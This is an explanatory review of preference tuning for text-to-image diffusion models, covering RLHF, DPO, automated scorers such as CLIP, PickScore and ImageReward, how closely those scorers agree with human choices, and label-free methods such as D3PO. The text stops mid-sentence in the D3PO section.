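# Relative scores on several objectives as a stand-in for human preference in image generation

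## Background: tuning an image generator to preferences

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that produces a picture from a written prompt. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned pictures from the internet, and it learns to produce pictures that resemble them. Users usually want something narrower. In *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) list the usual complaints, which are wrong object counts and colours, unrequested violent or explicit imagery, and blurry results. Preference tuning is a further round of training that shifts the generator towards the pictures people would choose. It normally starts from people's choices between pairs of images. Where no such choices exist, researchers have used a program that computes some property of each image, such as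 its file size or predicted beauty, and picks the image that scores better.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of this work concerns diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a real picture in many small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to undo the steps. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, until a clean image is left. In the usual notation, $x_T$ is the starting noise, $x_0$ is the finished image and $c$ is the prompt. In Stable Diffusion, the open model used in many of the experiments, the $x$'s are compressed codes for pictures, which saves computation.

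At each step the network predicts where the slightly cleaner picture should lie, and the sampler adds a small amount of fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta(x_t, c, t) + \sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, $\mu_\theta$ for its prediction, $\sigma_t$ for the preset noise level of that step, and $\epsilon$ for a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Because the step adds random noise, the same half-finished picture can lead to many slightly different next pictures, some more probable than others.

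Image generation can be treated as reinforcement learning, in which a system takes a series of actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) do this in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy picture. The action is the next, slightly less noisy picture. The policy, the rule that gives each possible action its probability, is the generator. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the score of the finished image. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at nearly the same formulation in *DPOK*.

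The reason for this detour is a problem with probabilities. To push a generator towards high-scoring images, one needs to know how probable it made each image and how that probability changes with the weights. For a finished picture this is out of reach, since countless denoising paths lead to the same picture and one would have to add them all up. For a single step it is easy. The step is a draw from a normal distribution with a known centre and a known spread, so its log-probability is (up to a constant) minus the squared distance between the picture drawn and the picture predicted, divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. The direction in which to change the weights is then

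$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right]$$

where $J$ is the average score and $r(x_0,c)$ the score of one finished image. In words: generate an image, score it once, and strengthen every step that led to it in proportion to the score. This is a crude way of giving credit. An early step that spoiled the composition and a late one that sharpened the edges get the same multiplier. On the other hand, the score can come from anywhere. The formula needs a number for each image and no knowledge of how that number came about, so Black and colleagues could use the size of a JPEG file as a reward.

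Many newer generators use flow matching, a related technique in which the starting noise alone determines the outcome of every step, leaving no alternatives to explore during training. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) solved this by adding noise to each step in a way that preserves the overall distribution of images. They also found that 10 denoising steps per image were enough during training, compared with 40 in normal use. *AdaGRPO* (2026) uses the same conversion, which allows denoising in recent generators to be treated as a series of actions too.

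### From human choices to a reward model

The standard way to use human judgments in tuning an image generator is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which image researchers adopted from work on language models. Raters see two images for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The two images and the rater's choice form a preference pair. A reward model learns from many such pairs to give any image a single score.

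To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that people prefer image A to image B as

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,A) - r(c,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(c,A) - r(c,B))}}$$

where $\sigma$ without a subscript is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and $1/(1+e^{-1.2})$ is about 0.77, so the model predicts that A wins 77 times in 100. Equal scores give 50%. Doubling the gap to 2.4 gives about 92%.

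Training the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $w$ is the winner and $l$ is the loser. In the example above, the loss is 0.26 if the raters chose A and 1.46 if they chose B, so the more surprising choice changes the scores much more.

The formula uses only the difference between two images' scores, so adding 10 to both changes no prediction. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward models predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal generator if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Scores for different prompts, such as a 7 for one and a 5 for another, therefore can't be compared using the pairs alone. The formula also simplifies by assuming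 that each image has the same score for everyone. In *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, Wallace, Dang and colleagues observed that their raters most commonly preferred energetic, dramatic imagery, and acknowledged that other people may prefer quieter scenes.

With a reward model in hand, the last stage tunes the generator to raise the score while a penalty holds it near the reference model, usually the generator as it stood before tuning:

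$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(c, x_0)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible images. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

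Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing a generator that moves too far from the original model. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it learned from, and without the penalty the generator may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. Fan and colleagues add that a generator can overfit to the reward and lose skills it had before tuning. The extreme case is reward hacking, where the score rises but people find the images no better, or even worse. In one experiment with a score trained on human choices, Liu and colleagues found that image quality held up without the penalty but the variety of images collapsed.

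The penalty can't be computed directly for a diffusion model, because nobody can compute the probability of a finished image. Fan and colleagues proved that the divergence between finished images is at most the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps, so they penalise that sum instead. Each term compares two normal distributions with the same spread, so it is proportional to the squared distance between the predictions of the tuned and reference models.

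### Direct preference optimization

RLHF trains two models in sequence, and the reinforcement learning stage is often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO) for language models, which learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

It rests on the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best possible generator takes the reference model's probability for each output and multiplies it by an exponential of the score:

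$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)\, e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$$

$Z(c)$ rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible output, which makes the formula useless as a recipe. Solve it for the score, though, and one gets

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

and the awkward last term is the same for both members of a pair. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the term cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

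$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_w\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w\mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(x_l\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

The first logarithm measures how much more probable the winner is under the tuned generator than under the reference model, and the second measures the same for the loser. Their difference, multiplied by $\beta$, serves as a score gap. The function $\sigma$ turns this gap into a probability that the winner is preferred, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.

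Before tuning, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser. With $\beta = 1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 1.39 and the probability rises to 0.80. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises only to 0.53, so the loss stays higher and training moves the generator further from the reference model. A larger $\beta$ therefore limits this movement, as a larger penalty would. Each pair also has a weight, which is largest when the tuned model still ranks the two outputs in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the language model could degenerate.

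No score appears anywhere in the DPO loss. It takes in which output won and nothing about the margin.

For images, the DPO loss requires the probability of a finished picture. Wallace and colleagues replaced that probability with a quantity that is easy to measure. They add noise to the winner and the loser and have both the tuned model and the reference model predict the noise. The loss falls when the tuned model improves on the reference model more for the winner than for the loser. There is some dispute about how closely DPO matches RLHF, and *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that their equivalence depends on an implicit assumption. Both remain in use, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026) presents the reward-model loss and the DPO loss side by side as ways to learn from preferences.

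### When there are no human choices

DPO removes the reward model but still needs preference pairs. Wallace and colleagues trained on 851,293 pairs, covering 58,960 prompts, after dropping the roughly 12% that were ties. The pairs came from users of a public web application, a supply few research groups can count on. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, gathered their own labels with 16 evaluators. They used 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds, with two images per prompt, for a total of 40,000 pairs to improve one property of one generator, the match between image and prompt.

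A large dataset of general preferences also helps little with a new task. For example, diffusion models have often drawn hands with the wrong number of fingers. Yang and colleagues point out that training a reward model for such faults would first require many deformed and normal images made from the same prompts. They knew of no reliable automatic judge at the time, so people sorted 1,000 pictures of hands in each of five rounds.

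For their safety experiment, Yang and colleagues generated 1,000 images per round for ten rounds, using prompts such as "provocative art" that could yield sexual or otherwise unsafe material. One person labelled all 10,000 images so that the generator would stop producing unsafe ones, and another checked the labels. It is harder to justify asking people to do this work when the material is more violent or explicit. Sparing them is arguably a better reason than saving money for giving the job to a program, provided the program can do it well enough.

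A program can replace the human rater and choose the preferred image without anyone looking at the pictures. Suppose a generator makes two images for the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk". An aesthetic predictor, a model trained on people's ratings of how attractive pictures are, scores image A 6.1 and image B 5.4, so the program marks A as preferred. The resulting preference pair has the same form as a rater's, so the DPO loss can use it unchanged. If the objective (the property to be increased or decreased) is instead small file size, and A takes up 140 kilobytes and B 90, the program marks B as preferred, which reverses the pair.

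Yang and colleagues describe this as using "the relative scale of objectives as a proxy for human preference", where a proxy is any score or rule that replaces human judgement. Their method, D3PO, applies a DPO-style loss to individual denoising steps. Rafailov and colleagues also labelled pairs by machine, using a classifier that estimates how positive a film review is. Wallace and colleagues did the same for images, ranking them with four scoring networks.

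To test whether comparisons can replace an objective's numeric scores, researchers can train one generator on the comparisons and another on the scores, then check whether the first reaches as high a score as the second. This test does not require human judges. Testing whether the objective tracks what people want requires a different experiment, because only people looking at the images can settle that question.

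Whether comparisons can replace exact scores in training is a separate question from whether those scores reflect human preference. For example, a method might shrink image files just as well from comparisons as from exact byte counts, but this would not show which pictures people like. When Yang and colleagues tested the opposite objective, large files, they wrote that "we consider larger images to be those preferred by humans". That is an assumption made for the test, not a finding about taste. Conversely, a score may follow human judgement closely, and training on comparisons alone may still discard useful information contained in the exact scores.

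The phrase "ground truth" makes the two questions easy to confuse because it has two meanings in this literature. Rafailov and colleagues use "ground-truth reward" for the hidden function assumed to generate people's choices. In their film-review experiment, they also use it for the classifier's score, which they could observe because the classifier had made the labels, and they note that the ground truth is unknown in the real world. Yang and colleagues use the phrase only in the second sense in D3PO. When they report results comparable to those of methods using ground-truth rewards, they mean methods trained directly on the file sizes or predicted beauty scores. A reader who took the phrase in its first sense would conclude that D3PO had matched what people really want, which those experiments did not measure.

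## Where the scores come from and how often they agree with people

A program that replaces the human rater needs a score for every image. A few objectives, such as file size, need only a simple calculation. Most of the others depend on neural networks trained on people's earlier ratings or choices, often of images from older generators. So a method advertised as having no human-labelled reward usually still relies on existing labels and only avoids collecting new ones.

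### How much human judgement a score already contains

File size is the clearest example of a score computed without human judgement. JPEG uses few bytes for smooth areas and many for fine texture, and measuring the file requires neither a prompt nor training data. A person only has to decide whether larger or smaller counts as better. Ba, Zhang and colleagues use file size as a rough measure of detail in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, but it is a weak guide to beauty. Images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 375 on their size measure and 6.31 on an aesthetic predictor, while images from FLUX.1-dev, another open generator, averaged 271 and 6.44.

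The CLIP score measures the match between image and prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. One network turns a picture $v$ into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a text $t$, and training makes the two lists point in similar directions when the caption belongs to the picture. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t) = \frac{E_{\mathrm{img}}(v)\cdot E_{\mathrm{txt}}(t)}{\|E_{\mathrm{img}}(v)\|\,\|E_{\mathrm{txt}}(t)\|}$$

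where $E_{\mathrm{img}}$ and $E_{\mathrm{txt}}$ are the two networks. People wrote the captions, so human judgement about what a picture shows went into the training. Judgement about which of two pictures is nicer did not. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, compare nine scorers, and one of them, VQAScore, measures the same match in another way. It is the probability that a question-answering model replies "yes" to the question whether the picture shows the text of the prompt.

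The LAION aesthetic predictor was trained on people's ratings of how attractive images are, and it scores an image from its CLIP embedding. It does not use the prompt, so an attractive image can score well even if it doesn't show what the prompt asked for.

Other scorers learned from choices between images for the same prompt. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used prompts that real users had written, with four to nine images for each. Over two months, annotators from a professional company rated the images for their match to the prompt, their fidelity and their harmlessness, and then ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of nine images yields up to 36 pairs, and 8,878 prompts yielded a total of 136,892. The network, also called ImageReward, builds on BLIP, which, like CLIP, learned from captioned pictures. It takes an image and its prompt, returns one number, and is trained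 with the Bradley–Terry loss. When the criteria conflicted, for instance when the prettier image matched the prompt less well, the annotators followed written guidance on the trade-off, so ImageReward partly learned that guidance.

PickScore and HPSv2 both start from CLIP. PickScore was trained on the choices of people using Pick-a-Pic, the web application that also supplied the pairs used by Wallace and colleagues. HPSv3 is newer and starts from Qwen2-VL, a language model that also accepts images. Safety classifiers, too, usually reflect people's earlier decisions about what is unsafe. The table gives the training data as Shen and colleagues and Xu and colleagues describe them. Its last column gives the approximate range of average scores in those two papers and in the one by Ba and colleagues, after removing the factors of 10 or 100 that some papers apply.

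| Scorer | Input | What it learned from | Averages in published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | image and prompt | pictures and their captions | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | image only | people's ratings of attractiveness | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| ImageReward | image and prompt | 136,892 pairs ranked by trained annotators | −1.6 to 1.4 |
| PickScore | image and prompt | users' choices among more than 500,000 images | 19 to 23 |
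| HPSv2 | image and prompt | 798,000 choices on 433,000 pairs | 0.17 to 0.29 |
| HPSv3 | image and prompt | 1.5 million annotated pairs | −7 to 7 |

Scores can go beyond these values. A cosine can range from −1 to 1, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not bound ImageReward's output. ImageReward's zero point is also arbitrary, so a negative score does not mean that people dislike the image.

### Orderings that need no comparison

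Researchers can also arrange matters so that they know the better image before anyone, or any scorer, has compared the two. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Fake it till You Make it*, start from 500 images that they would like the generator's output to resemble. The images come from a public collection called JourneyDB, and they have no labels and no partners. A network called GAN-RM then learns to tell these 500 from the generator's ordinary output. It takes only the image, passes it through CLIP's picture network and a few further layers, and returns a number $\hat y$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image belongs to the chosen set. The loss for one image is

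$$-\big[\,y\log \hat y + (1-y)\log(1-\hat y)\,\big]$$

with $y=1$ for a chosen image and $y=0$ for an ordinary one. An ordinary image that the network rates at 0.1 costs 0.11, and one that it rates at 0.9 costs 2.30.

Five hundred examples are not many, so Liu and colleagues add generated images to the training data. The trained network scores a new batch, and they add low-scoring images to the ordinary set. They add the top-scoring images to the chosen set with a partial label, $e^{-\alpha r}$ for the image at rank $r$, where $\alpha$ sets how fast the label shrinks down the ranking. Then they train the network again. To tune the generator, they make ten images per prompt and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. After each round, they retrain GAN-RM on the improved generator's images, which are harder to tell from the 500 examples.

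The procedure doesn't require anyone to compare two pictures, but it works only as well as the choice of the 500 images. Another problem is that GAN-RM can use any feature that separates the two sets. If JourneyDB images happen to be darker than the generator's, darkness raises the score, whether or not anyone likes dark pictures.

*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) presents DDSPO, a method with a version that uses no preference labels. This version randomly deletes between 40% and 70% of a prompt's tokens (words or pieces of words) and assumes that the full prompt leads to a better match than the shortened one. At each denoising step, the reference model predicts the noise in one half-finished picture using the full prompt, and in another using the shortened prompt. Training keeps the tuned model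 close to the reference model's prediction for the full prompt and pushes it away from the prediction for the shortened one. The tuned model always receives the full prompt.

For beauty, Kim and colleagues have a language model, Llama 3, rewrite each prompt so that it should produce an uglier picture. The type of damage affects what the generator learns. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, random deletion raised the score on GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether the requested objects appear as described, from 0.42 to 0.50, while ugly rewriting raised it to 0.48. On HPSv2, ugly rewriting did better, raising the score from 26.88 to 27.51, compared with 27.28 for deletion. Of the methods here that aim at something people want, this one probably contains the least human preference. It replaces people's choices with the assumption that a damaged prompt produces a worse picture. That assumption is hard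 to dispute for matching the prompt but less secure for beauty, where it relies on a language model's idea of what makes a picture ugly.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, make preference pairs by damaging good pictures. They object that in many existing pairs both images are flawed, so the label only marks the less bad one and the generator gets no example of a good one. Their winners are professional photographs. For each photograph, one program finds the most eye-catching region and an old inpainting model (a generator that fills in part of an existing picture) redraws it, generally worse. The redrawn copy is the loser, and it differs from the photograph only in that region. Results were similar when the loser was instead a picture that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the photograph's caption.

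This procedure depends on human choices at several points. The photographs come from HPDv3, a human-preference dataset whose makers took them from photography platforms and filtered them for aesthetic quality. Chen and colleagues kept the more colourful ones, then chose the final 512 pairs by taking the photographs with the highest PickScore, which comes from a model of Pick-a-Pic users' choices. Their claim to need no manually annotated preference pairs is true of the 512 pairs themselves, but selecting those pairs relied on the human labels behind PickScore.

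### How often scorers and people choose the same image

The usual test of a scorer is to count how often it gives the higher score to whichever of two images a person preferred. Guessing would be right half the time. Xu and colleagues ran this test on 6,399 comparisons from 466 held-out prompts, labelled by annotators whose choices agreed relatively well with the researchers' own. The CLIP score picked the annotators' favourite in 54.8% of comparisons, the aesthetic predictor in 57.4%, and ImageReward in 65.1%.

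ImageReward matches an annotator's choices about as often as another annotator does. Its agreement rate was 65.1%, while in the same paper two annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs on average, and two researchers on 71.2%. This disagreement between people limits how often any scorer can match a single annotator. To estimate the limit, suppose annotators choose independently, and on every pair each of them picks the more popular image with probability $p$. Two of them then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.653 when $p \approx 0.78$. A scorer that always picked the more popular image would therefore agree with any one annotator 78% of the time. If some pairs are easy and others are a toss-up, as they surely are, the limit is lower, and in the extreme case it falls to 65.3%. The best possible scorer would therefore beat ImageReward by at most about 13 points.

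More data of the same kind doesn't seem to close that gap quickly. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 65.1%.

The figures also depend heavily on whose choices the scores are compared with. Ba and colleagues tested several scorers on pairs from Pick-a-Pic, where users had chosen between images for their prompts. They also added a third, more detailed image to each pair and ranked it first. In the table below, only the first two columns of figures are based on human choices.

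| Scorer | Annotators' favourite (Xu and colleagues) | Pick-a-Pic users' favourite (Ba and colleagues) | Added detailed image over the users' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 54.8% | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 57.4% | 50.9% | 77.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | no figure | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | no figure | 74.8% | 75.4% |

On the annotators' pairs, ImageReward beat the CLIP score by ten points. On the Pick-a-Pic pairs the two were level, and the aesthetic predictor did no better than chance. Pick-a-Pic users may have cared more than the trained annotators about getting what they asked for, which could explain the difference. PickScore led on the Pick-a-Pic pairs, but it was trained on choices made in the same application. Its 74.8% therefore measures how well it predicts Pick-a-Pic users, and HPSv2's 67.0% is probably a fairer indication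 of how well a scorer predicts choices from a source it wasn't trained on.

These results are for single pairs, which are what matter when a program labels training data. Averages over many images are much more reliable, so a scorer that mislabels a third of the pairs can still rank generators fairly well. Xu and colleagues ranked six generators by their own human evaluation on 100 prompts and by average score. ImageReward produced the same order as the human ranking. The CLIP score's order had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human one, and it put Stable Diffusion 1.4 first, while people put it fourth.

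In practice, researchers pair the best and worst images from a larger set instead of labelling random pairs. Shen and colleagues choose from 16 candidates, and GAN-RM chooses from ten. If a scorer's mistakes are random, this should help a good deal, because random errors rarely turn the worst of 16 into the best. If the scorer consistently favours something, such as saturated colours, this selection makes things worse, because the top image is likely to be the most saturated of the 16 and training on the pair reinforces saturation. Accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error.

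### Do scorers mark down richer images?

Ba and colleagues claim that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP are biased against detailed, attractive images because they give higher scores to images that contain only what the prompt mentions. For the prompt "a fox", a plain image of a fox would score higher than one of a fox in a misty wood at dawn, though most people would prefer the second.

Their explanation splits the information in an image, $I(v)$, into a part that it shares with the prompt, $I(v;t)$, and a part that the prompt doesn't mention, $I(v|t)$. They then approximate the CLIP score as

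$$\mathrm{CLIP}(v,t) \approx \frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v;t)+I(v|t)\big)}}$$

Suppose a prompt contains 10 units of information and the image covers all of them. If the image contains nothing else, the formula gives 1. If mist and trees add another 10 units, it gives 0.71, and if they add 30, it gives 0.5. The score falls because extra detail increases the denominator without changing the numerator.

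The formula is less of a problem for images that still miss part of the prompt. If the information an image shares with the prompt doubles, the image's total information has to more than quadruple before the score drops. Ba and colleagues attribute the drop to extra information growing faster than shared information, but that alone is not sufficient. The penalty should therefore appear mainly in good generators, whose images already cover the prompt. This fits their view that the existing scorers helped older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and harm newer ones.

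The cleanest evidence comes from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, which generated one set of images from simple prompts and another from the same prompts elaborated by a language model. With the elaborated prompts, the average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and BLIP's image-text matching score fell from 0.831 to 0.757, while the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, rose from 6.56 to 6.78. The explanation predicts these changes. But the scorers trained on human preferences fell very little: HPSv2 from 0.277 to 0.276, PickScore from 22.03 to 22.01 and ImageReward from 0.955 to 0.914. Because ImageReward is trained with a Bradley–Terry loss, its drop of 0.041 corresponds to a 51% chance that people prefer the image from the simple prompt, which is a very small bias.

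There are other reasons to doubt the account. The formula describes a cosine, but the score from ImageReward also fell slightly, and ImageReward merges image and text inside the network instead of computing a cosine. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the same paper's claim that CLIP's training leads it to keep only the image information that helps match an image to a text. If the network has already discarded the mist and the trees, they can't enlarge the denominator. There is also a simpler explanation for the drop. A language model that elaborates "a fox" adds things nobody requested, and if some of them crowd out the fox, as they may, a score for match to the prompt should fall.

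Showing that the scorers are wrong would require asking people whether they prefer the elaborate image. The ranking that Ba and colleagues use for training and testing puts the elaborate image first by rule. In 75% of pairs, PickScore gave the elaborate image a higher score than the image users had preferred. The figure was 72% for HPSv2, 53% for the CLIP score, and 48% for a similarity score from BLIP, the only scorer they tested that fell below half. This comparison is also confounded, because newer generators made the elaborate images and may simply have drawn them better.

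Ba and colleagues built two replacements. The ICT score, which follows directly from their explanation, measures how far the image contains the prompt. Its training labels stop rising once the CLIP score passes a threshold, so that extra detail is not penalised. The HP score uses only the image and was trained on the ranking, which puts the elaborate image first. They report an average accuracy of 88.8% for the product of the two, ICT-HP, against 79.0% for PickScore. That average covers three kinds of pair, and ICT-HP scored 100% on the two kinds that involve the elaborate image. Because the labels for those pairs follow a rule, the perfect result suggests that the scorer learned the rule, perhaps by recognising the newer generators. On the third kind, where people had chosen between the images, ICT-HP scored 66.4%, below PickScore's 74.8% and about level with HPSv2.

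Their user study is better evidence. Ten people compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo tuned on the HP score to the untuned version 71% of the time, and to a version tuned on PickScore 62% of the time. So training towards elaborate images did produce pictures that people liked more. But they preferred the version tuned on the ICT score, which tests the explanation, to the untuned version only 56% of the time. People seem to have responded to better-looking pictures in general, and removing a penalty on detail may have had little to do with it. It is fair to conclude that the CLIP score and BLIP's matching score give little or no credit for detail beyond the prompt, and sometimes deduct for it. The evidence that scorers trained on human preferences do the same is weak.

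### Judging one proxy by another

User studies are slow and small, so most papers test a new proxy by checking whether it agrees with older ones. Liu and colleagues show that the images GAN-RM ranks higher also tend to have higher PickScore, HPS and ImageReward values. They also tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on GAN-RM's pairs and compared it with Diffusion-DPO, Wallace and colleagues' method, which used human labels. The GAN-RM version averaged 0.240 on ImageReward and 20.03 on PickScore, compared with 0.180 and 19.87 for Diffusion-DPO. On the larger generator SDXL, Diffusion-DPO scored higher on both.

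Agreement among scorers can come from either of two causes. They may all be tracking what people like, or they may share the same error. Let two scorers give

$$s_1 = q + b + e_1, \qquad s_2 = q + b + e_2$$

where $q$ is how much people like the image, $b$ is a bias that both scorers share, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are their separate random errors, and all of these are independent of one another. The correlation between the scorers is

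$$\mathrm{corr}(s_1,s_2) = \frac{\mathrm{var}(q)+\mathrm{var}(b)}{\mathrm{var}(q)+\mathrm{var}(b)+\mathrm{var}(e)}$$

With variances of 4 for $q$, 0 for $b$ and 1 for each error, the scorers correlate 0.8 with each other, and each correlates 0.89 with what people like. With variances of 1 for $q$, 3 for $b$ and 1 for each error, the scorers still correlate 0.8 with each other, but each correlates only 0.45 with what people like. Telling the two cases apart requires human judgements, because comparing the scorers with each other can't distinguish them, however many images are used.

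A shared bias is quite likely, because GAN-RM, PickScore, HPSv2, the aesthetic predictor and the CLIP score all use CLIP's networks in some form. If CLIP misses a malformed hand, all of them may miss it. The remaining measure in the GAN-RM comparison, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the statistics of two sets of images. Liu and colleagues computed it against JourneyDB, which supplied their 500 target images. The improvement from 72.1 to 63.6 shows that the generator's output moved closer to JourneyDB, which is what they trained it to do. In their one direct test of preference, 14 people compared images for 50 prompts and chose the tuned model over plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 74.4% of cases. This small study supports the claim that GAN-RM helps, but not the claim that it equals human labels, because nobody was asked to compare it with Diffusion-DPO.

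Training and evaluation are more closely linked in the work of Chen and colleagues, who used PickScore both to help select the 512 training photographs and as one of the tests. The largest gain they report is on HPSv3, where Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 10.0 to 12.8, compared with 10.8 for Diffusion-DPO. But HPSv3 and the dataset that supplied the photographs come from the same paper, and if HPSv3 learned to rate those photographs highly, a generator that imitates them will score well on it. Eighteen people did prefer the tuned model to the alternatives on 60 prompts, so the improvement is real, but we can't tell how large it is from the scores.

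In one of their side experiments, they replaced the photographs with AI-generated images that were popular on Civitai, a site for sharing such images, and all six automatic measures rose further. The published scores fit two explanations. Popular AI images may be better training examples than professional photographs, or scorers trained largely on AI images may give higher scores to images that look AI-generated.

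DDSPO's results on beauty depend more on other proxies than its results on prompt match do. Kim and colleagues measure prompt match with benchmarks that test whether the right objects appear with the right attributes, which is closer to counting than to judging taste. For beauty, they rely on HPSv2 and PickScore. The version without labels raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's HPSv2 score from 26.95 to 27.46, and a version trained on Pick-a-Pic labels reached 27.60. These results are good evidence that the method raises both proxy scores, but only indirect evidence that people would notice the difference.

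Shen and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to avoid this circularity. They tuned two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill, with a DPO loss, changing only the scorer that labelled the pairs, and then had all nine scorers grade every result. They also used GPT-4 as an outside judge of beauty, structure and match to the prompt. As a rough measure of noise, they included a control trained on randomly labelled pairs, which changed GPT-4's grade by 0.2 points for BrushNet and 0.4 for FLUX.1 Fill on their main benchmark.

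For BrushNet, the scores disagreed with GPT-4's grades. Training on HPSv2's choices raised HPSv2 from 27.5 to 27.8 and also raised HPSv3, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, but GPT-4's grade rose only from 79.4 to 79.9. Training on PickScore's choices lowered HPSv2 to 27.3 but raised GPT-4's grade to 82.7, the highest of all. When Shen and colleagues added more training data labelled by HPSv2, four of the scores kept improving while GPT-4's grades fell markedly, so those scores alone would have made the decline look like an improvement.

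They attribute the disagreement to opposite biases in the two scorers. In their examples, training on HPSv2 produced bright, intricate, vividly coloured pictures, and training on PickScore produced dim, plain, muted ones. BrushNet's pictures are already vivid, so training on HPSv2 overdid these qualities. FLUX.1 Fill's are plain, and there HPSv2 training got the best grade from GPT-4, 84.7 against 84.2 for PickScore, though that gap is barely larger than the noise. The biases may not come from the scorers alone, because Ba and colleagues, who tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo by a different method, saw nearly the reverse, with PickScore adding detail and HPSv2 mostly changing the tone.

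The analysis is weakest where it relies on GPT-4 as an ideal evaluator, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge is an "untested assumption". Like the scorers, GPT-4 learned from human material and may have its own biases. Their user study offers a partial check. Thirty volunteers compared FLUX.1 Fill, tuned on an average of all the scorers' rankings, with rival inpainting models. They preferred it to HD-Painter by 62% to 15% and to ASUKA by 58% to 13%, with the rest ties. GPT-4 also rated the tuned model highest (87.6), but its margins differed from the volunteers', with HD-Painter close behind (85.0) and ASUKA far behind (75.1). GPT-4's ratings and the scorers' differed on whether the version trained on HPSv2 was better than the one trained on PickScore, but the volunteers never compared those two.

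## Letting score comparisons stand in for human choices: D3PO

A tuning method has to turn a scorer's scores into changes in the generator, however closely the scorer matches people's taste. D3PO (Direct Preference for Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization), from Yang and colleagues, does this using only which of two scores is higher.

### One round of training

A round begins with a prompt, say "fox", and one draw of random starting noise. The generator makes two images from that noise, taking 20 denoising steps for each. The images differ because the sampler adds fresh noise at each step. The program saves every intermediate picture, then scores both finished images and marks the higher-scoring one as the winner. If the scores tie, the pair has no effect on training.

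Training then goes back over the saved pictures one step at a time. At step $t$ it uses the pictures before and after the step on the winner's path, $x_t^w$ and $x_{t-1}^w$, and the matching two on the loser's path, and it lowers the loss

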